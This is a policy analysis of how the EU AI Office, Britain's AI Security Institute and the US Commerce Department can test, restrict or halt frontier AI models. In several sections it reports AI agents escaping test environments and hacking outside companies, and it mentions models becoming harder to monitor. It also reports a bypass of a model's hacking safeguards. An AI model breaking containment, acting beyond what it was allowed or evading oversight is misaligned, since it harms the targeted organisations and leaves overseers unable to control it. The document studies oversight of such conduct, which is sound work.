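The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands documents, asks for access or requests measures. If, during talks about measures, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The owner of the Davis-Besse reactor avoided a shutdown order by making a similar offer, though the Commission would at least have to adopt a formal decision.

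To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access through the API that customers use or through deeper technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. This power could give evaluators more time with a model than developers usually allow. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that access to models "will become mandatory" where necessary once the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

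Article 93 uses the word "request" even for a recall, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores its request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

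The law explicitly requires an evaluation only before an order to reduce a risk. In principle, the Commission could impose a restriction after reviewing just a few documents, though judges would probably expect it to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. A developer gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. In the power-grid case, an ordinary hearing would end after the model was on sale, so the Commission would have to declare the matter urgent, act first and hear the developer afterwards. It has never tried this with an AI model, and it would be relying on test results that the developer disputes.

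### How the Commission chose its experts

The Commission took almost a year to assemble the scientific panel, inviting applications in June 2025 and appointing the members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission had intended to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the Commission gained its full powers. But the panel existed for only the last two months of that year.

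*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The European Commission decides the panel's size, picks its members and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. Commission staff, including the AI Office, provide the secretariat.

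The first members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and reports that most members work in universities.

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interests of their own or of close relatives that others could reasonably see as a conflict. The Commission publishes these declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

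The ban on contracts between a provider and an expert may have a gap, because it does not mention contracts with the expert's employer. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models by agreement with their developers. Excluding everyone who works for such organisations would make the panel more independent, but it would also lose some of the few people who have tested unreleased frontier models. Publishing the declarations and keeping members away from cases involving their employer's clients seems a sensible compromise, and the rules already require the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks.

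### The qualified alert

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter duties. Members can start work on an alert without an invitation from the office. More than half of the panel, currently at least 31 people, must support the alert, and it must set out the facts and the reasons.

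The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can pause this period by asking for more information. If it acts, it must first inform the AI Board, and the secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on the measures.

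The office must therefore consider an alert but does not have to act on it. The regulation does not expressly require the office to give reasons for closing an alert, which is odd because it does require written reasons when the office refuses to obtain documents for the panel. The panel has a weaker formal right to an answer than American accident investigators or Britain's climate advisers.

The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and a few other matters, but this requirement does not mention alerts. The panel could therefore issue an alert, and the office could close it, without the public hearing of it. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss those who breach it, so they cannot freely protest in public if the office ignores them. Requiring the office to publish its reasons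 for closing an alert, with dangerous details removed, would turn the procedure into a proper comply-or-explain rule with little added burden.

The panel also has no power of its own to obtain evidence. A member whom the secretariat has put in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a developer, but only if a third of the panel supports the request. The office has another two weeks to decide and may refuse if it considers the demand unnecessary or disproportionate. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid. With so little access and staff support, the panel will probably find it easier to issue warnings based on public evidence than to discover dangers itself.

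Still, an alert could be useful to an office that wants to act. Article 92 mentions an alert as grounds for an evaluation, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss the concerns of 31 experts than those of a few officials. In the power-grid case, the evaluator could send its results to panel members if its contract with the developer allowed it. But gathering 31 votes and waiting up to two weeks for the office's decision would likely take longer than the ten days available. The panel may adopt a "silence procedure", under which a proposal can pass unless someone objects by a deadline. That could speed up the vote, but the office would still have up to two weeks to decide.

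### Questions after the July breakouts

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the Act, so Benifei's complaint may be about timing.

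The Commission first used its new powers in late August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with the safety recommendations they received. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had not asked every developer because it was already in close contact with some. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

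In the autumn, the AI Office asked both companies about the breakouts. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The scientific panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October and then helped write the questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

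The panel has influenced enforcement mainly by drafting questions. The Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention a qualified alert, and the Commission has not announced a model evaluation under Article 92.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

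Nearly five months is a long time for an AI investigation, though this is partly excusable because the Commission could not compel anyone to answer before August. Both breakouts happened after the duty to manage systemic risks began but before the Commission could fine anyone for neglecting it. That could help the companies in court, where their lawyers would probably argue that the fines cannot apply to earlier conduct.

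### Models used only inside a company

Both breakouts happened during testing, which is a more serious legal problem. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers the incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release, but the exemption makes it uncertain how early the Commission could use that power.

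Article 55 gives the Commission its best counter-argument. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act also count a model's life from the start of its main training run. On this reading, a company that sells a powerful model in Europe should have assessed whether the model might escape during earlier tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the breakouts as a failure to meet this duty. OpenAI's notification under the Act fits this reading, though the company may just have been cautious.

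The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model escaping and hacking a real company probably does not fit that definition.

The Commission's argument is much weaker if the developer never sells the model in Europe. The duties apply to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act's introductory text, which guides judges but does not bind them, says the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore sell weaker models, use its strongest only for its own research, and probably keep that model outside the AI Office's authority.

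If the internal model then broke into a European hospital's computers, it would affect people's rights and the Commission would have a better claim to act, but only after the harm had happened. To close this gap, lawmakers would have to extend the duties to a developer's own use of a model, perhaps above a certain level of capability. They would also need a way to enforce those duties against developers whose laboratories are mostly in the United States. Fines on the products such a company sells in Europe would give the EU some leverage, though none over a company willing to leave the European market.

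### An enforcer that also promotes AI

The AI Office has little legal independence. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the office legally means the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* shows. The Act gives its head no fixed term and the office no protected budget. Virkkunen oversees enforcement and is also in charge of "technological sovereignty", the effort to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The office also promotes European AI. In November 2026 the Commission's website advertised its call for European AI companies to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt new technology.

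This conflict is somewhat different from the one at Japan's former nuclear regulator, because most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The Commission has an economic reason to be lenient with Mistral, the French developer, but much less reason to protect OpenAI. American companies might fear that an enforcer with an industrial policy will be harder on foreign companies. The office has some protection from outside pressure, since the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments and the Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. Neither safeguard would stop the Commission from dropping a case for its own economic or diplomatic reasons.

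Staffing is a more immediate weakness. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The FAA had more people in the office that oversaw Boeing. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission also reserved the right to interview companies' staff and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may reveal more than a small team could find by reading documents.

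In November several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter about enforcement. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The request for independent checks is well founded, because Chubu's manipulated earthquake data got past a much more experienced regulator in Japan.

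Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission points to its power to impose large fines and bans, and Virkkunen said in October that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This answers critics who think the law is too weak, but not those who doubt that the office has enough staff to use it, a concern the new posts partly address. Virkkunen has also urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Act gives her no power to approve a model before its release, so she could only urge them.

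The United States could also retaliate. McNeil notes that earlier EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had irritated President Trump, whose government opposes international AI regulation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen has replied publicly that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs, and that the EU will keep enforcing its rules. There is no public evidence that trade worries have slowed the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Commission is also responsible for trade talks with Washington, and while it can postpone a fine until a trade dispute cools, it would have to decide on an urgent order against an American model within days.

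## The UK's AI Security Institute and the proposed AI regulator

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the technical expertise that the EU's AI Office is short of, but none of the Office's legal powers. It has more than a hundred technical experts, and leading developers have often let it test their models before release. But it cannot order a developer to share a model, fix it or delay its release. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI, and no British law required the developers to share them. Two months later AISI's directors warned the prime minister that AI might advance beyond human control, and he published their letter the next day. Two parliamentary committees now want Parliament to pass laws on AI, but the government has not decided whether to legislate.

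### How AISI began

Rishi Sunak launched AISI around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that his government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. Its researchers publish research and test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how easily users can get around a developer's safeguards.

AISI gained access to unreleased models slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI their next models to test. Later that year AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Pre-release testing then became common, but always under agreements that either side could end.

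Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who attends Cabinet, said in his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" (Narayan, 2026). AISI put its funding in 2025 at about £66 million a year. In November 2026 the government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much would go to AISI.

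The AI Security Institute (AISI) has most likely moved to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, though this is hard to confirm. Its home page describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but that is probably out of date, because the government has since moved science and innovation to the new department. Narayan works for both the new department and the Cabinet Office. When a body has its own statute, the law names the minister responsible for it. Ministers can move AISI, rename it or change its remit without asking Parliament, and in February 2025 they changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security".

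### The bill that never arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

Ministers postponed the bill in early 2025, reportedly in part to stay close to the new Trump administration. Later that year they talked about a broader bill that would also cover copyright. They had introduced neither bill by the time Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026.

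Kyle's plan would have given AISI some independence and made it harder for a developer to break a promise of access. But as he described it, the plan would not have let anyone stop a release. In the power-grid case, the developer could have kept its promise by giving AISI the model to test, then released it on schedule whatever AISI found.

### Two losses of access in one month

In early September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic offered the model only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

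On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The official reason was to secure American systems before partners saw the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to have complied. OpenAI declined to comment, so whether it complied is less clear.

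The White House soon reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

AISI did nothing to cause its loss of access, and its own actions probably had little to do with regaining it. Advocates of voluntary testing usually assume that developers will keep cooperating as long as they trust the testers and find them useful. In September the companies may well have trusted AISI as much as before, but their own government had asked them to wait, and they had no legal duty to Britain to cite in reply.

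### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of 11 MPs, published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in British AI law. The table lists the gaps, with the reason each one matters in the second column.

| Gap | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Nobody has fixed the level of risk at which the government should act |
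| Legal powers for access to models | AISI tests only what developers lend it |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The public has to take a company's word |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | A model can do harm before its release |
| Safety evidence before release | A developer does not have to show that a model is safe enough |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The government may learn of a failure from a company blog |
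| Power to restrict or halt deployment | A release can go ahead despite a serious warning |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |
| Liability and redress | People harmed by AI may have nobody to claim against |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who report a danger may lose their jobs |

The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent. But it warns that cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor the disclosure of incidents, a warning the events of September had made more credible. A legal right of access would still have to specify when access begins. If it began shortly before release, AISI would have no access during the months when the developer's own staff were already using the model, which is why the committee lists controls on internal use as a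 separate gap.

AISI can find out whether a model will help someone attack a power grid by testing the model itself. To find out whether the developer really monitors its internal AI agents, and how often that monitoring fails, it would also need records and interviews with staff. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told the prime minister at a hearing on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A developer may have good security reasons for redactions, but outsiders can't judge those reasons when the developer alone decides what to remove.

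The committee's argument for a power to stop applies almost exactly to the power-grid case. It observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". British AI law has no provision that would settle such a dispute.

A power to stop also requires closing the first gap in the table, the lack of a threshold for unacceptable help to an attacker. Without that threshold, the developer could fairly complain that nobody had told it the rules.

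### Who should hold the powers

The committee insists that a government accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers must decide how much risk is acceptable. It also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI relies on. These aims support having a separate regulator with AISI as its technical adviser. Ministers and Parliament would set the acceptable level of risk, AISI would test the models, and the regulator would decide whether a particular model exceeded that level.

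The MPs don't expect one law to be enough. They suggest combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The general duty resembles British workplace safety law, and would let a regulator act on a danger that nobody foresaw when Parliament wrote the rules.

Another parliamentary committee had called for a regulator two months earlier, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with harm that AI is already doing to people's rights. The committee heard about sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. Many British regulators can tackle some of these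 harms, but no single body coordinates their work. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions.

It also objects that large developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses often know less about the risks. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the proposed regulator would cover the entire AI supply chain.

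A regulator with such a wide remit would have plenty to do immediately, and the public would see the point of it before any catastrophe. But complaints about existing products could easily take up most of its time. Checking a recruitment tool for discrimination requires different skills from testing whether a model can break into a power grid, and frontier testers are scarce. If Parliament creates a single AI regulator, it would be wise to give the frontier work its own staff and budget. Having two regulators would avoid this competition for attention, but a company that built a frontier model and sold products based on it would answer to both.

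### The letter of 29 November

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026. They wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. It might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains why this worries them. Faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and test safeguards, and each generation of AI would have more influence over the next.

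According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), De Zoete and Burnikell also told Burnham that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will always behave as its developers want. Their main conclusion, about which they "remain highly uncertain", was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

Burnham read parts of the letter aloud on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The transcript is in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He set out four principles:

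- People must be able to control AI, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies for 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

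It is hard to say how much the letter changed, though few technical bodies get this kind of attention from a head of government. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and told MPs that his intervention also came from conversations with the two company heads and with other leaders. Downing Street published its announcement and the letter ten minutes apart. AISI gave authoritative reasons to act to a prime minister who already wanted to. Nobody yet knows what would happen if a prime minister found such a letter inconvenient.

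### What rests on a prime minister's choice

Very little of AISI's influence has a legal basis, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | What it rests on | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's existence, remit and budget | Ministers' decisions, with money that Parliament approves | Ministers |
| Pre-release access | Agreements with developers | The developer, or in practice its home government |
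| Publication of the November letter | Burnham's decision | Not applicable |
| AI Cabinet committee | Burnham's decision | This prime minister or the next |
| Manchester Compact | A proposal to other G20 members | Any member that refuses to sign |
| Government replies to parliamentary committees | Parliamentary convention | A government willing to ignore it |

The Climate Change Committee can publish its advice even if ministers object, and ministers have to answer its annual reports. AISI has no such right to publish, and Burnham had no duty to answer its letter. The announcement of the Cabinet committee did not mention a seat for AISI. British Cabinet committees consist of ministers and meet in private, so the public may never learn whether AISI's advice reached a meeting or what ministers thought of it.

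Informal access has one advantage, speed. If AISI were the evaluator in the power-grid case, its directors could probably reach the prime minister the same day, and he could call the developer's chief executive that evening, while the EU's scientific panel would still be collecting votes. But the prime minister could only ask for a delay, and a chief executive with a launch date and impatient investors could refuse.

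A short statute could give AISI rights like the Climate Change Committee's and require ministers to reply within a few days when it warns of a severe risk. Ministers might resist because they would lose control over when bad news comes out, but that loss of control is a good reason for Parliament to insist on the statute.

### The government's position

Burnham's ministers have neither promised a frontier AI law nor ruled one out. After AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a possible conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair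 of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told MPs in written statement HCWS314, *Artificial intelligence update*, that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended, and that the ability to control these systems had to keep pace with what they could do. The incidents he listed came from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

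Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he said ministers would legislate "wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. Some of this caution may reflect disagreement inside the government. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

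Narayan compared AISI's task with that of the factory inspectors whom Parliament created in 1833. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison supports building expertise, but it does not support leaving AISI as it is. AISI has experts but no right of entry, while the 1833 inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's permission and enforce the law against him.

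Burnham's November plan takes the same approach. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Reporting could help a power company respond to an attack, but it would not stop the release of the model that made the attack possible.

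### Would powers cost AISI the developers' trust?

Developers can speak fairly freely to AISI because it cannot punish them. If AISI could use what they said to block a product, developers' lawyers would want to attend, and engineers would answer only the questions they were asked. AISI seems to value not being a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to help industry develop better practices, which might later inform formal standards.

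Trust is valuable, but it achieves less than the argument implies. It didn't protect AISI's access in September. And drug companies speak candidly to the American drug regulator even though it can halt their trials, because they want its advice and will need its approval. A developer might be similarly open with a British regulator if talking early made a later hold less likely.

A better reason to keep testing apart from enforcement is that the two jobs treat uncertainty differently. AISI's directors could tell the prime minister that they were highly uncertain and still be useful to him. If a regulator wrote the same thing in an order to stop a release, the developer would probably quote it in court. If AISI had to defend every finding against a developer's lawyers, it might publish fewer early warnings and find it harder to recruit people who mostly want to do research.

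AISI's incident last summer is another reason. Testing dangerous models is risky, and someone other than AISI should investigate when its tests go wrong. Congress separated American accident investigators from the aviation regulator for a similar reason.

Keeping AISI separate from the new regulator also has drawbacks. The regulator would need specialists who could understand AISI's results, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool. Passing papers between the two bodies would take time, which matters in a ten-day dispute. Developers might still be guarded with AISI, because they would soon notice if everything they told it reached the regulator.

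The law could deal with this by stating what AISI must report to the regulator. The regulator could demand access to a model and send AISI to test it. AISI would have to report any result above a defined level of danger, but could keep the rest of its research with a company confidential. Developers would then know which findings could be used against them before they gave AISI access. They might still share less than they do now, but Britain would no longer depend on their goodwill in the most serious cases.

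### Companies outside British reach

Most leading developers are in the United States and China, which the Commons committee describes as outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, as the EU does, with fines or a ban for companies that refuse. But such a rule would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain, and it could not cover a model that a company used only in its American laboratories.

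If British law had required developers to share models sold in Britain, a company could have answered the White House's September request by saying that it had to share its model or delay its British launch. Under a binding American order, it would have to delay. British businesses would then wait for a tool that their competitors already had, and ministers who want the country to adopt AI quickly would be under pressure to waive the rule. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so it has less leverage over developers. It might do better to negotiate an agreement for American and British testers to examine new models at the same time.

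Chinese developers pose almost the opposite problem, because many of them publish their models' weights. AISI can download and test these models without permission, but no regulator can withdraw them once they are published. AISI found that the leading open models now match the cyber abilities of frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. So if the American model in the power-grid case did help attackers, a British order to delay it might gain only a few months before a similar model was free to download. The delay would still be useful if AISI could tell grid operators what to repair.

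## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

The US government forced two frontier models off the market on 12 June 2026. Neither Britain nor the EU has yet done this to any model. No American law gives the government a power designed for the purpose, and it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days. The order worked within hours, but the department did not publish its evidence, and several lawyers doubt it had the authority to act.

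### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The review was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026). The government had not published standards or procedures for the review when Anthropic launched its models a week later.

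Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use for defending software. The US government, AISI and private testers helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

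Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

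Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

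### How export control reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this through public regulations, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they usually concern specific foreign customers. The department had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product.

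Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, a BIS regulation, allows such a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before.

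The order covered people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. This rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as exporting it to that person's home country. For instance, a company may need the same licence to show controlled chip designs to a foreign engineer in California as it would to send them abroad.

It is much less clear that a chatbot user receives any technology. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology, and that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. BIS advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends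 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

The department could reply that a rival can collect enough of a model's answers to train a similar model, so access does transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts this, because the rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. But Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of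 answer. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later. A company facing criminal penalties will usually obey an order before questioning its legality, so a power with a doubtful legal basis can be almost as effective as one with a sound basis, at least for a few weeks.

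### A grave danger or a narrow flaw

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company for not taking the request seriously. Fox Business reported that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround, and that it gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

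Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested several weaker models and found that they could produce the same results. Even its small Haiku 4.5 model reproduced the most serious result.

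The developer in the power-grid case makes the same defence. In Fable's case the defence was fairly easy to check, because government testers could give the same tasks to other models. The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks", and he referred to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. His remarks don't establish whether CAISI had examined Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter.

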